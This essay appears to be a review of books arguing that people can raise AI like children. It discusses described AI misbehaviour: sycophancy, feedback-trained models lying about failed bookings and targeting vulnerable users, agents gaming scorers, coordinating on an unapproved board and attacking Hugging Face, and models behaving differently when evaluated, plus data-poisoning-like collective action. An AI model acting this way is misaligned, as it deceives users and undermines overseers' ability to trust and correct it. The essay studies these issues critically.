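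In post-training, OpenAI combines reward signals that measure, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update included several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, such as better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

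OpenAI hasn't published its real numbers, but an example with invented ones shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the company's main signal and 0.6 on users' approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.8. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.76 to 0.56. If it counts for only 30%, the flattering answer wins by 0.71 to 0.66. As in a feed, only the company's weighting has changed.

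Users' approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. The company gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The results of its standard tests also looked good, though none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

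OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), ChatGPT began praising virtually any idea, including delusions and destructive plans. One person complained on OpenAI's forum, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, that it called users brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays a case from Bloomberg in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and got them. OpenAI says that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

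By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. This changed the model's context but not the weights that produced the flattery. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

This episode is good evidence that the public's reactions can shape a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It is less clear how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. The company said only that user feedback "can sometimes favor" agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift. Outsiders can't check this, because OpenAI published neither its reward signals nor a version of the update without the ratings.

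The episode doesn't fit Gawdat's advice, however, that people should be kind to AI so that it will learn kindness. Users could turn a model into a flatterer without being unkind, just by pressing thumbs-up when an answer pleased them. A grumpy user who presses thumbs-down on empty praise does more to make a model honest than a gentle one who rewards every compliment. Although unconditional love may be good for a child, approving of every answer is a poor way to train a model if developers use that approval as a score.

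Public complaint also helped to get the update withdrawn, which is a different kind of influence from teaching a model by example.

### When a model learns whom to flatter

A few months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what happens when a developer trains a chatbot directly on users' ratings, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with a small version of Meta's Llama 3 that already had safety training. Another language model played the users and rated the replies. The researchers trained the first model on these ratings, let it talk to more simulated users, and repeated the process.

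The researchers tried four kinds of conversation. In one, a user tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence, wanted encouragement. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. In the third, a user asked for advice on whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and in the fourth, a user asked about politics.

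Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and got worse. The model learned to encourage drug use, to claim that a failed booking had succeeded, to leave out the risks of a harmful choice, and to agree with extreme political views. The researchers found similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion weights.

They also tested what happens when most users give sensible ratings. In the conversations about temptation, they set up only 2% of users to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice.

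Training on user approval pushes a model to treat users differently when it can tell them apart. Suppose that out of 100 users, 98 approve of honest advice and 2 approve of harmful encouragement. A model that is honest with everyone pleases 98 users, and one that encourages everyone pleases 2. A model that can tell the two groups apart can please all 100. In the experiment, the model could do this because the context included a description of each user, which for the 2% implied that they were gullible. Williams and colleagues report that the result held even without this explicit hint.

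This is a worse problem for the parenting claim than flattery in general is. Gawdat and De Kai both hope that AI will learn to behave well if enough people do. Here 98% of users rewarded good advice and received it themselves, but that didn't protect the other 2%.

The obvious remedies worked only partly. Williams and colleagues mixed in standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, which did little to reduce the harm but made the model look better on standard tests. They also used another model to filter out conversations in which the chatbot had behaved badly. That often helped, but in the booking conversations the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead tried to talk users out of travelling. Tests for sycophancy and abusive language often detected nothing unusual in the trained models.

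The study's main weakness is that it used simulated users, who may have been easier to exploit than real ones. The researchers also admit that one of their settings was unrealistic. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues, published at about the same time, in which training on human judgements led models to mislead real people in less dangerous tasks. The GPT-4o update is a looser comparison. It showed that ratings can push a commercial model towards agreement, but OpenAI didn't report that the model had singled out vulnerable people.

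Williams and colleagues note that paid raters are harder to exploit in this way than users, because a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer. Saved memories give a chatbot information about its user, which makes this targeting easier.

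## What readers could change by acting together

Gawdat admits that his own good habits make no overall difference while only a minority shares them, and he expects AI to change only if everybody joins in. Rifkind couldn't see why everybody would change if the few thousand people who direct AI wouldn't, and Gawdat replied only that there was no other way.

Gawdat's case would be stronger if a small part of the public could change how AI behaves by acting together. Researchers have studied this question since 2023 under the name algorithmic collective action.

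### A small dash on a résumé

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, start with a firm that trains a model on data from a large population. A share of the people, α, agree to alter their own data in the same way, and the others carry on as before. The firm trains on the mixture:

P = α × P* + (1 − α) × P0

Here P0 is the ordinary data and P* is the group's altered data. Suppose that some freelancers want a job site's software to label them as web developers. They add an unusual mark to their résumés and give those résumés the label "web developer", hoping that the software will link the two. The group's success, S, is the probability that the trained model gives this label to a randomly chosen person who adds the mark. Hardt and colleagues prove that

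S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × Δ × ξ − ε / (1 − ε)

ξ is an upper limit on the share of ordinary résumés that already carry the mark. Δ measures how strongly those résumés point to some other label. It is the largest gap between the probability of a résumé's most likely label and the probability of "web developer". ε measures how far the firm's model falls short of the best possible one.

Suppose the site has 25,000 résumés, and one ordinary résumé in 10,000 happens to carry the mark, so ξ is 0.0001. Suppose also that Δ is 1, the worst case, and ε is 0. If 25 freelancers join, α is 0.001, and the formula gives a success rate of at least 90%. This is mainly because 25 of the marked résumés have the label the group wants and only two or three might have another, so a model that follows the majority learns the group's label. With a slightly worse model, where ε is 0.05, the guarantee falls to about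 85%.

Hardt and colleagues tested this on nearly 30,000 real résumés from a freelance platform. They ran more than 2,000 training runs of a language model that learned to predict people's IT skills. The simulated group marked its résumés with a small dash after every 20th word, a symbol the other résumés didn't use. When the group could change both text and labels, it controlled the model's predictions with fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés. Putting the dash after every 10th or 50th word made little difference.

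Real freelancers often can't change the label a platform gives them, so in a second test only people who already had the desired label added the dash. About 10% of them had to take part, which was 1% of all résumés for database administrators, 2% for web developers and 5% for software developers. The model then included the desired skill in its list for anyone who used the dash, but it didn't reliably put that skill first, because the rest of the résumé often pointed strongly to another skill. The group did much better when the researchers scrambled some of the labels, which weakened that competing evidence.

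The researchers edited the résumés themselves, so the experiment shows what a coordinated group could teach a model, but not whether 125 freelancers would agree to use the same dash.

### Why good manners are a weak signal

The same formula is much less encouraging for ordinary good behaviour, which is common. The table gives the share of people that is enough for a 90% success rate, again with Δ at 1 and ε at 0.

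| How many people already give the signal | Share that is enough | Out of 25,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 25 |
| 1 in 100 | 9.1% | 2,273 |
| 1 in 10 | 50% | 12,500 |
| 3 in 10 | 75% | 18,750 |

An odd dash belongs in the top row and "thank you" somewhere near the bottom. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, so a smaller group may succeed. If polite people already got nearly the treatment the group wanted (Δ = 0.1), 23% would be enough in the last row instead of 75%, but the group would have little left to change.

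The group also wins less than parents usually hope for. The freelancers change how the model treats résumés with a dash, but the result doesn't show that it will treat anyone else better. A planted signal works more like a password, whereas parents want a child to be decent to people who have never heard of the family's private signals.

Hardt and colleagues also analyse making a model ignore something, a goal closer to what De Kai wants. In a feed, users might try to make the system predict the same reaction to a post whether or not it is angry. Their reactions are the labels the system learns from, which gives them an advantage over the freelancers. Each member would have to react to an angry post as people typically react to a calm one on the same subject. The more anger affects reactions, the more users the guarantee requires. If anger changes the chance of a reply by 1 percentage point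 on average, one-sixth of users is enough to guarantee a 90% success rate. If it changes the chance by 20 points, the same guarantee requires 80% of users.

Then there is the problem of getting people to join. Hardt and colleagues borrow a standard model from economics in which joining costs a person c, members enjoy the full benefit S, and outsiders enjoy part of it, γS. Joining pays only if

S − c > γS, or S > c / (1 − γ)

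With a cost of 0.2 and outsiders getting half the benefit, joining is worthwhile once S passes 0.4. If outsiders get 90% of the benefit, S would have to exceed 2, which is impossible because a success rate can't exceed 1. An AI that had learned kindness would presumably be kind to everybody, including people who had been rude online, so γ, the outsiders' share of the benefit, would be close to 1. This is Rifkind's objection expressed in algebra. It isn't decisive, because people vote and pick up litter for reasons the model leaves out. Some of Gawdat's habits also avoid the problem, since someone who skips tempting videos gets a better feed whether or not anybody else does.

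### Fans, rivals and wary companies

Some groups do coordinate. Hardt and colleagues mention social media users who share screenshots of harmful posts instead of the posts themselves, so that the platform's algorithm won't promote the originals. *Sync or Sink* (2025) cites a 2021 news story about Taylor Swift fans swapping tips for making her old album *Fearless* disappear when she released a new recording of it. People who want AI to be nicer generally lack the fans' single clear target and easy way to pass on instructions.

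This kind of collective action has been tested realistically in music. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes an experiment on a large system that suggests songs to continue a playlist. Adding one song to many randomly chosen playlists in the training data was an effective way to make the system recommend it more often, while changing a single playlist had little impact. Participants would need hardly any technical skill, though somebody would have to build an app to organise them.

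Collective action is harder when several groups act at once. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) finds that the outcome depends on the groups' sizes and how closely their aims agree, and *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) studies the same problem. If 25 freelancers use the dash to mean "web developer" and 40 others use it to mean "database administrator", the first group's effort will probably fail. De Kai's informal polling suggests that users would split similarly, since the people he asks disagree widely about how much of a feed should challenge them.

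*Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) concludes that a group may sway an algorithm that no single person can manipulate, and that larger platforms may be more vulnerable to such groups. *Crowding Out the Noise* (2025) considers firms that train with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a model. Such a firm would presumably be harder for a small group to influence.

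In the basic theory, the firm also learns from whatever it receives, but real developers delete repeated passages and filter out spam. Once an engineer notices a mark rare enough for 25 people to teach, it is easy to search for. Hardt and colleagues insist that their groups aren't attackers, because the members are pursuing legitimate interests, but they acknowledge that the technique is close to data poisoning, in which someone plants examples to corrupt a model. The formula applies equally to people with worse motives. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack for what happened to its chatbot Tay.

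### Withdrawing data

Users can also put pressure on a company by withholding their data together. Vincent and colleagues studied these "data strikes" and later treated them as one form of "data leverage", which also covers redirecting or altering what people contribute.

A strike can hurt a company by giving it less data to learn from, but it may also teach its system the wrong thing. Suppose 500 of 10,000 similar users reply to angry posts, so the system estimates a 5% chance of a reply. If half of all users leave at random, 250 of the remaining 5,000 reply, and the estimate stays at 5%. But people who leave a platform in protest are more likely to dislike the anger. If 4,000 users who never replied leave, 500 of the remaining 6,000 reply. The estimate rises to 8.3%, and the feed shows more angry posts to everyone who stayed.

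Gawdat seems to have sensed this. He advises readers against "going off the grid" and wants them to keep using the good parts of social media. By this arithmetic, that is the better course for someone who wants to teach the system. Leaving makes more sense as a way to cost the company money.

The people who can withhold text from language models in bulk are mostly website owners. When the Swiss developers of Apertus respected owners' requests not to use their text, they lost about 8% of their English training text, a noticeable but not crippling loss. A strike would probably hurt more if it withheld scarce material, such as specialist journals, than if a few million people stopped posting about their everyday lives.

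### The parent-teacher association

De Kai calls on the public to take part in a parent-teacher association (PTA) for technology companies, and he means it as more than a metaphor. According to *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, his book suggests that readers form PTA chapters and gives a link for getting involved. Ten months after publication, the reviewer followed the link and found only a sign-up page for De Kai's newsletter, which carried book promotion and articles about AI culture and never mentioned PTAs.

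The newsletter doesn't seem to have changed course since. Reletter's *Raising AI by De Kai*, a directory entry from June 2026, lists its five latest issues. One is a request to recommend the newsletter and another is a preview of the book. The other three cover a papal encyclical on AI, Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, and an investment bubble in one type of AI model. De Kai may be organising people elsewhere, but these issues don't explain how to join a chapter.

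Chapters could do some of what the theory calls for by settling on one demand, telling members how to act on it and recruiting more people. But members would still lack a head teacher who knows who they are and has to see them again next term, as parents at a real school have. A company can ignore a club of its users unless the club can harm its interests.

Real parents have run into this over AI in New York's schools. The founder of PACES, a group that began because parents couldn't find the information they needed on the subject, writes for the campaign group Fairplay that "Parental engagement is not the same as shared governance". The founder advises parents to find out who holds the power and get into the rooms where those people make decisions.

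### Complaints, purchases and votes

Users can change a feed by skipping videos, without anyone at the company deciding anything. Complaints work only if someone there reads them and gives way. This can happen quickly, as when OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, but that fault was obvious and embarrassing. A company may find it much easier to ignore complaints that its feed is slightly too angry.

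Gawdat relies more on what people buy. He argues that if everybody refused to buy the next iPhone until it did something useful, such as helping them live more sustainably, Apple would make that phone. But Apple would see only that sales had fallen, and might conclude that the phone was too expensive. A boycott needs a clear demand. Gawdat does ask readers to state their disapproval in public. Oddly, he wants the machines ("the smart ones") to take notice, "not the politicians and business leaders".

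He thinks less of democratic methods. He writes that votes and petitions are "bureaucracies that never lead to anything more than a count" and that they often drain the energy from a cause. This is sometimes a fair description of petitions. Fairplay, for example, has one calling for a five-year pause on AI, which signatures alone won't bring about.

Gawdat's claim is much too strong as a description of votes. According to Class Size Matters' *Three simple steps to take to help protect NYC kids* (2025), New York's legislature had passed a bill requiring security audits and racial bias tests for any AI program that government agencies, including schools, use. Schools would also have to tell parents which AI products they use. In December 2025 the bill was waiting for the governor's signature, so Gawdat could fairly point out that it wasn't yet a law. But the campaign still had energy. Its forum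 on AI in schools was standing room only, and people watched online from as far away as Idaho.

A law also deals with the free riders. Once it is in force, a school has to comply even if none of its parents went to a meeting, so the campaign doesn't have to persuade everyone first.

De Kai, unlike Gawdat, supports regulation, but he told an audience at Georgetown University that guardrails and regulations alone won't save us, because people remain role models for AI whatever the rules are. That is reasonable, but the rules also determine how much control people have over the example they set. For instance, European privacy law includes a right to object, and Meta gave Europeans, but not Americans, a form for keeping their posts out of its training data.

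## The child comparison and technical writing on alignment

Both books assume that an AI responds to its upbringing much as a child does. The idea goes back at least to 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing suggested building a machine with a child's mind and educating it, instead of programming an adult mind. *Formal Raising* (2026), which traces the idea from Turing to current research, recounts that he thought an adult mind came from its initial state, its education and its other experience. Gawdat and De Kai write almost entirely about education and experience, but the best-known objection to raising a kind AI concerns the initial state.

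### A lever without its machinery

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this objection in 2008 and called the mistake the Detached Lever Fallacy. The name comes from a science-fiction programme he had heard about, in which the heroes capture an alien ship that can fly through asteroids. The captain pulls off the lever that switches this ability on and takes it back to his own ship, which can then fly through asteroids too. In reality, the lever would do nothing there, because the machinery it controlled is still on the alien ship.

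Yudkowsky thinks people make the captain's mistake when they propose to raise an AI in a loving family. Affection works on a child because evolution built the child's brain to respond to it. He compares the child to an animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather. Such an animal needs more genetic machinery than one whose coat is always thick, because it also has to sense the cold and respond by growing fur. An observer who sees only the weather change and the coat grow may conclude that the cold did it all. People similarly see kind parents and a kind child, and overlook the inherited machinery because every child they have met has it.

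Without that machinery, upbringing has little effect. A fish raised by Mormons would not become a Mormon. Even children don't simply absorb what is around them. Those who grow up hearing a makeshift mixture of languages turn it into a full language, with a grammar that the adults' speech lacked. Yudkowsky also concludes that building an AI that grew kind in response to loving parents would be harder than building one that was kind from the start.

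Scott Viteri's post *Nature < Nurture for AIs* argues that upbringing matters more than design. In a comment on it, Steven Byrnes, who writes about AI safety, imagines a chess program that wanders round a family's house until it finds a chess set, then plays against itself for ten years. The program learns from experience, but it would play the same way whether the family was kind or cruel.

This is a strong argument against the hope that affection can replace engineering. It is less clearly right about language models. Yudkowsky imagined programmers writing an AI's emotional responses line by line, but a language model learns its responses from human text, and perhaps learns some of the missing machinery too.

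### Characters learned from text

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) make the best case for this reply in *The Persona Selection Model*. In a story that a version of Claude completed before post-training, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Marks and colleagues think that pretraining teaches a model to play a huge number of characters in this way. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to.

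The theory would explain some odd behaviour. Claude models sometimes express distress at repeated requests for harmful material, though the researchers know of nothing in the models' post-training that would directly reward this. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Researchers have also found evidence inside the models, where they can pick out patterns that are active when a model reads text in which people flatter, keep secrets or speak sarcastically. When they artificially strengthen one of these patterns, the Assistant starts to behave in the same way, so the model seems to use what it learned about people when it plays the Assistant.

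If this is right, a kind word to a chatbot does have an effect. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells one of these characters, but they acknowledge that they don't know how complete the theory is. They also discuss the possibility that a model has aims of its own and plays the Assistant only to achieve them.

The theory answers Yudkowsky better than it supports Gawdat. A model that has learned how a grateful son responds to love has also learned how swindlers and sulking teenagers respond to it, and the developer decides which of them it plays. Byrnes points out another difficulty. Suppose a text predictor spends its childhood learning to predict what it hears. When its mother says "How are", its best continuation is "you doing, my sweet child?" It has learned to continue her speech, whereas a child learns to answer her. Viteri suggests separating what the model hears from what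 it does, so that it can learn from the first and act through the second. He concedes that a programmer has to set this up, but thinks little intervention would be needed.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, reply that imitating a trait isn't the same as having it. In *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they observe that an AI imitating a drunk person doesn't become drunk. That is true, but an AI that drove like a drunk person would still be dangerous, and one that reliably acted kindly would still be welcome. The objection matters more if the imitation breaks down in situations unlike any that people have written about, which a machine much cleverer than people would often face.

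### How far parents shape children

The comparison also relies on parents having a large effect on how their children turn out. Researchers estimate this effect by comparing identical twins, who share almost all their genes, with fraternal twins, who on average share half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in one home, so if the home made people agreeable, fraternal twins should be about as alike as identical ones. The simplest calculation uses the correlation within pairs, which is 1 for perfect resemblance and 0 for none:

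share due to genes = 2 × (identical − fraternal)

share due to the shared home = 2 × fraternal − identical

Suppose the correlation for some personality trait is 0.46 in identical twins and 0.24 in fraternal twins. Genes then account for 44% of the differences between people, and the shared home for 2%. The other 54% comes from measurement error and things that siblings don't share, such as friends, illnesses and luck. These figures are invented, but studies of adult personality usually find similar ones.

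Twin studies mostly cover ordinary homes, so they don't show that neglect or cruelty is harmless. Families also pass on some things, such as a language and often a religion. Parents may have more influence on a child's accent than on the child's temperament. A model's developers have far more influence than parents do, because they choose its initial state as well as its training and can start again if they dislike the result.

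### Who the parents would be

De Kai calls the public AI's parents and the technology companies its schools. *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations* disputes this, arguing that a parent takes responsibility for a child, controls its early surroundings and shapes its values before it goes out into the world, and that users do none of these things. Children also copy classmates and neighbours, who are not their parents.

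The reviewer therefore assigns the roles differently. Research scientists, who design the learning algorithms, resemble evolution because they determine what kinds of mind are possible. The engineers who train a model are its early parents. Companies that build products with the model make later parental decisions about its surroundings, and users are the community it moves through. Regulators are like child protection services, which are supposed to step in when parents fail but often lack the money. De Kai partly invites this reading by writing that research scientists invent "more advanced species of newborns".

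For chatbots, the reviewer's version fits the evidence better. A school takes in a five-year-old who already talks and has a temper, but a developer trains the model from random weights, and most users first use it after training has ended. The roles are less distinct for recommendation systems, because the company keeps adding users' reactions to the training data, though it still sets the engagement objective.

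The reviewer's version may flatter the engineers, whose company sells the AI's labour, runs thousands of copies of it at once and replaces it with a newer model within a year or two. In *Presidential Column*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik suggests that people trying to solve the alignment problem should look at caregivers generally, including grandparents, baby-sitters and preschool teachers. This describes childhood more accurately, but it makes it harder to say who is responsible when an AI turns out badly.

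### Pets and mothers

Kate Darling, who studies how people relate to robots, prefers to compare them with animals. Her 2021 book, *The New Breed*, looks to the history of domestication for guidance on living with robots. A reader raised the animal comparison in a comment on the review, since people have to teach pets as well as children. The comparison makes responsibility clearer in one respect, because nobody blames the public for setting a bad example when a dog bites someone. Domestication also worked largely by breeding the tamer animals over generations until their young were tamer from birth, which is rather like a developer rewarding some of a model's answers and discouraging others. But pets don't become smarter than their owners, so the comparison offers little guidance on the future that worries Gawdat.

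Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate often called the godfather of AI, reverses the child comparison by putting people in the role of the baby. He told a Las Vegas conference in August 2025 that AI should have "maternal instincts" towards people (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). Hinton expects any smart AI that acts on its own to develop the aims of staying alive and getting more control. The one existing case he could point to in which the less intelligent party controls the more intelligent one is a baby and its mother. He also thinks most AI mothers wouldn't want to lose the instinct, because they wouldn't want us to die.

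Unlike Gawdat, Hinton doesn't depend on the AI being grateful. But Yudkowsky's objection still applies to his argument. A baby's cry influences its mother because evolution shaped mothers to respond to it. Someone would have to build the same response into a machine, and Hinton assigns that work to technology companies, not to the people in the baby's position. A baby also has only limited control over its mother. It can wake her at night, but she decides where it lives, what it eats and whom it meets.

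### Chasing the score

In both books, an AI learns mostly by copying. Technical writing on alignment pays more attention to what an AI learns from scores, because a system can get a high score without doing what the score's designers intended. Good examples may not prevent this, and a small calculation shows why.

Suppose a model writes programs, and the developer rewards any program that passes a set of automatic tests. An honest attempt passes 30% of the time, while a trick that fools the tests passes 90% of the time. If the model starts by using the trick in 1% of its attempts, then out of 1,000 attempts, 297 honest ones and 9 tricks pass. If the developer trains the next version to imitate the attempts that passed, tricks make up 9 of the 306 examples, or 2.9%. The odds of a trick triple in every round because a trick is three times as likely to pass.

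Now suppose the developer had first trained the model on many examples of honest work, so that it started out cheating only once in 1,000 attempts.

| Rounds of training | Cheating, starting at 1% | Cheating, starting at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 1% |
| 4 | 45% | 8% |
| 6 | 88% | 42% |
| 8 | 99% | 87% |

The good examples made cheating ten times rarer at the start and delayed the result by about two rounds. If they had removed cheating completely, the developer would have had no tricks to reward. But a rate of zero is hard to distinguish from one in a million, and even from that starting rate, most attempts would be tricks after 13 rounds. Real training is more complicated, and developers look for tricks and penalise the ones they find.

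In July 2026, OpenAI agents (language models that act on their own with software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during scored hacking exercises. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined about 1,300 records of what the agents did, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. One agent concluded that it couldn't solve its task legitimately and set up a message board that OpenAI had not approved. Within hours, agents using the board had found a general way to cheat. They then spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate, because they mistakenly expected the automatic scorer to disqualify them for it.

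About 1,200 agents used the board over the week, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The reason they gave most often in their written reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. They rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

The agents also showed some qualities that parents try to teach. They shared what they learned, and some deliberately ended their own attempts in order to get information for the others. Their cooperation made the cheating more effective. The investigators examined the agents' conduct and reasoning rather than their training, so their findings don't establish how the agents came to care so much about the score, though nobody has suggested that they learned it from rude users.

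### Small lessons with large effects

A lesson can also teach far more than its teacher intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained language models to answer simple programming requests with insecure code. According to Marks and colleagues, the models then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In a related experiment, a model trained to use archaic bird names stated that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the 1870s and 1880s.

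Marks and colleagues explain both results by asking what kind of character would have written the training examples. Somebody who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably careless or malicious, so the training makes the Assistant more like such a person in general. Somebody who uses obsolete bird names probably lives in the nineteenth century. The explanation gets some support from a way of preventing the malice. If each training request explicitly asks for insecure code, the model learns to write it without becoming malicious elsewhere, much as a child can play the villain in a school play without becoming one.

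This is the most childlike thing the technical literature reports about language models, since it suggests that their good and bad traits are linked, as a person's often are. But it is poor support for the parenting claim, because the models had presumably learned from as much human kindness as any others, and a narrow set of examples chosen by researchers was enough to override it.

The effect also varies by question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that some questions drew much worse answers than others after the narrow training, and they could partly predict which ones from the models' internal activity on the questions before that training. They also tried different training schedules, but found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better in general. What a model learns from new training therefore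 depends partly on the effects of its earlier training, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view of children than to the blank slate.

### Writing the values down

Gawdat wants AI to learn its values from how people behave, but the companies that make chatbots increasingly write the values down. Anthropic has a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI has a Model Spec, first published in 2024. The Model Spec covers, among other things, whose instructions come first. OpenAI's own rules outrank those of a business that builds a product on the model, and the business's instructions outrank the user's, much as parents' instructions to a babysitter outrank the child's.

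A document has no effect on a model until the developer uses it in training. In the method that Anthropic described in 2022, the model answers a request, criticises its answer against a written principle, and rewrites it. The developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. Then the model produces two answers to each new request, and a model picks the one that better fits a principle. The developer uses those choices to train a scoring model, whose scores serve as the reward in further training. If the principle is to avoid flattery, for example, an answer that points out a flaw in a business plan should be chosen over one that calls the plan visionary.

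Viteri, who wants alignment researchers to be "good parents", thinks this method is too heavy-handed and compares it to the old AI systems that ran on hand-written rules. The comparison seems unfair, because a principle such as "be honest" leaves the model to work out what honesty requires in a given case. But the method does share a weakness with any scoring method, because a model can learn to produce answers that merely look honest to the model scoring them.

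Written values also give the public a way to influence AI other than through clicks, because people can read a published rule and object to it. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles, which Anthropic then used to train an experimental model. Those people had more say in that model's values than they could have had by being polite online, though the company decided whether to ask them.

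In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) say they think developers teach models values too late. They compare adding values after pretraining to "putting lipstick on a pig", because the model has already formed most of its patterns of reasoning. They propose bringing up a model much like a child. The developer would add "Today I'm reading Moby Dick" to the novel's text, so that the model learns everything as the experience of a single "I". A kind grandfather might teach it about forestry and include some lessons about stewardship. It would learn simple definitions of honesty early on and face difficult dilemmas in medicine or law much later.

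Aydin and colleagues use language close to De Kai's but give the public no role in raising AI. They want existing language models to rewrite the training data, so the grandfather would also be a language model. Their paper contains no experiment, and they describe it as food for thought. The pretraining study by Tice and colleagues supports starting before post-training. It does not support Aydin and colleagues' insistence on values from the very first word, since stories about good AIs worked almost as well when added late in pretraining.

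### How anyone would know

Parents judge how they are doing by watching the child, and neither book gives readers much else to judge by. Gawdat gives people habits to adopt but no way to tell whether any AI has improved because of them. De Kai at least wants companies to publish the criteria their systems use to decide what to hide, which outsiders could then check.

Developers can do things that no parent can. They can copy a model, change one thing in each copy's training, and give every copy the same test. They can look for internal patterns associated with flattery or secrecy. They can often read the model's written reasoning, which is how METR and Redwood learned why the agents were attacking Hugging Face.

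These checks have weaknesses. OpenAI's release tests in 2025 didn't include one for sycophancy. A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Marks and colleagues cite a study by Hua and colleagues in which researchers trained a model on documents stating that it added a certain kind of label to its code only during evaluations. The model then added the labels when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. The labels were harmless, but a model could similarly behave well only during evaluations.

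The companies also do much of the checking themselves. METR wants them to keep systematic records of incidents like the July attack and to investigate the worst ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Ideally, independent researchers would run or at least review these investigations. Investigators would examine the motives behind an agent's misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. That amounts to asking how an AI was brought up, but the evidence would come from the company's training records.

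### Intelligence and ethics

Gawdat is optimistic about the distant future because he expects ethics to improve with intelligence, with a superior mind finding the right answers by itself. He quotes his former wife, Nibal, who said of their children that she had no right to raise them to be what she wanted and was there to help them become who they were always meant to be. On this view, people's main task is to stop letting their own confusion get in the machine's way.

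The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any goal. A brilliant machine could, for example, want only paperclips. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at finding ways to achieve a goal. Learning more about the world helps a machine achieve its goals, but no amount of knowledge determines what those goals are, just as improving a chess program doesn't make it feel sorry for its opponent.

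Bostrom and Gawdat could both be right, because Bostrom argues about what is possible and Gawdat about what is likely. Most machines might grow kinder as they became more intelligent, even if nothing forced them to. Gawdat would need a reason to expect this, and Viteri offers one. He imagines octopuses that have invented the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots. They would first have needed computers, factories and worldwide trade, and therefore the ability to cooperate in very large groups. He thinks they would have reasonably human values, because large-scale cooperation and a widening concern for others go together.

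This argument is appealing, but a civilisation can cooperate well within itself and still treat outsiders terribly, as human empires have. Viteri admits that a civilisation of paperclip makers might also be well organised, and leaves the full argument for later. He doesn't find much comfort in the argument, because he expects AI to become smart before it becomes wise, and to later regret killing people in its teenage years.

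Gawdat's other hope is that AI will look after people as grown children look after their parents. In *Will AI treat us as its "parents"?*, also on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that almost all mammals and birds care for their young, but in only a few species do the young care for their parents. Humans came to do so because our childhoods are long, grown children can help raise their siblings, and grandparents pass on useful knowledge. Families that looked after their old people therefore left more descendants. None of this is likely to apply to an AI.

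Yudkowsky and Soares also think an AI with something like a child's love for its parents could be dangerous. Natural selection in effect trained humans to have as many surviving descendants as possible, but people mostly care about things that used to go along with that, such as sex and sweet food, and many use contraception. Training an AI to love its parents might similarly make it fond of something that merely resembled love during training. The AI might then keep people alive against their will, for instance. It could understand what people meant by love and still care about its own version, so teaching a machine the meaning of kindness may not be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares can't know that this would happen, and they say the actual outcome is impossible to predict.

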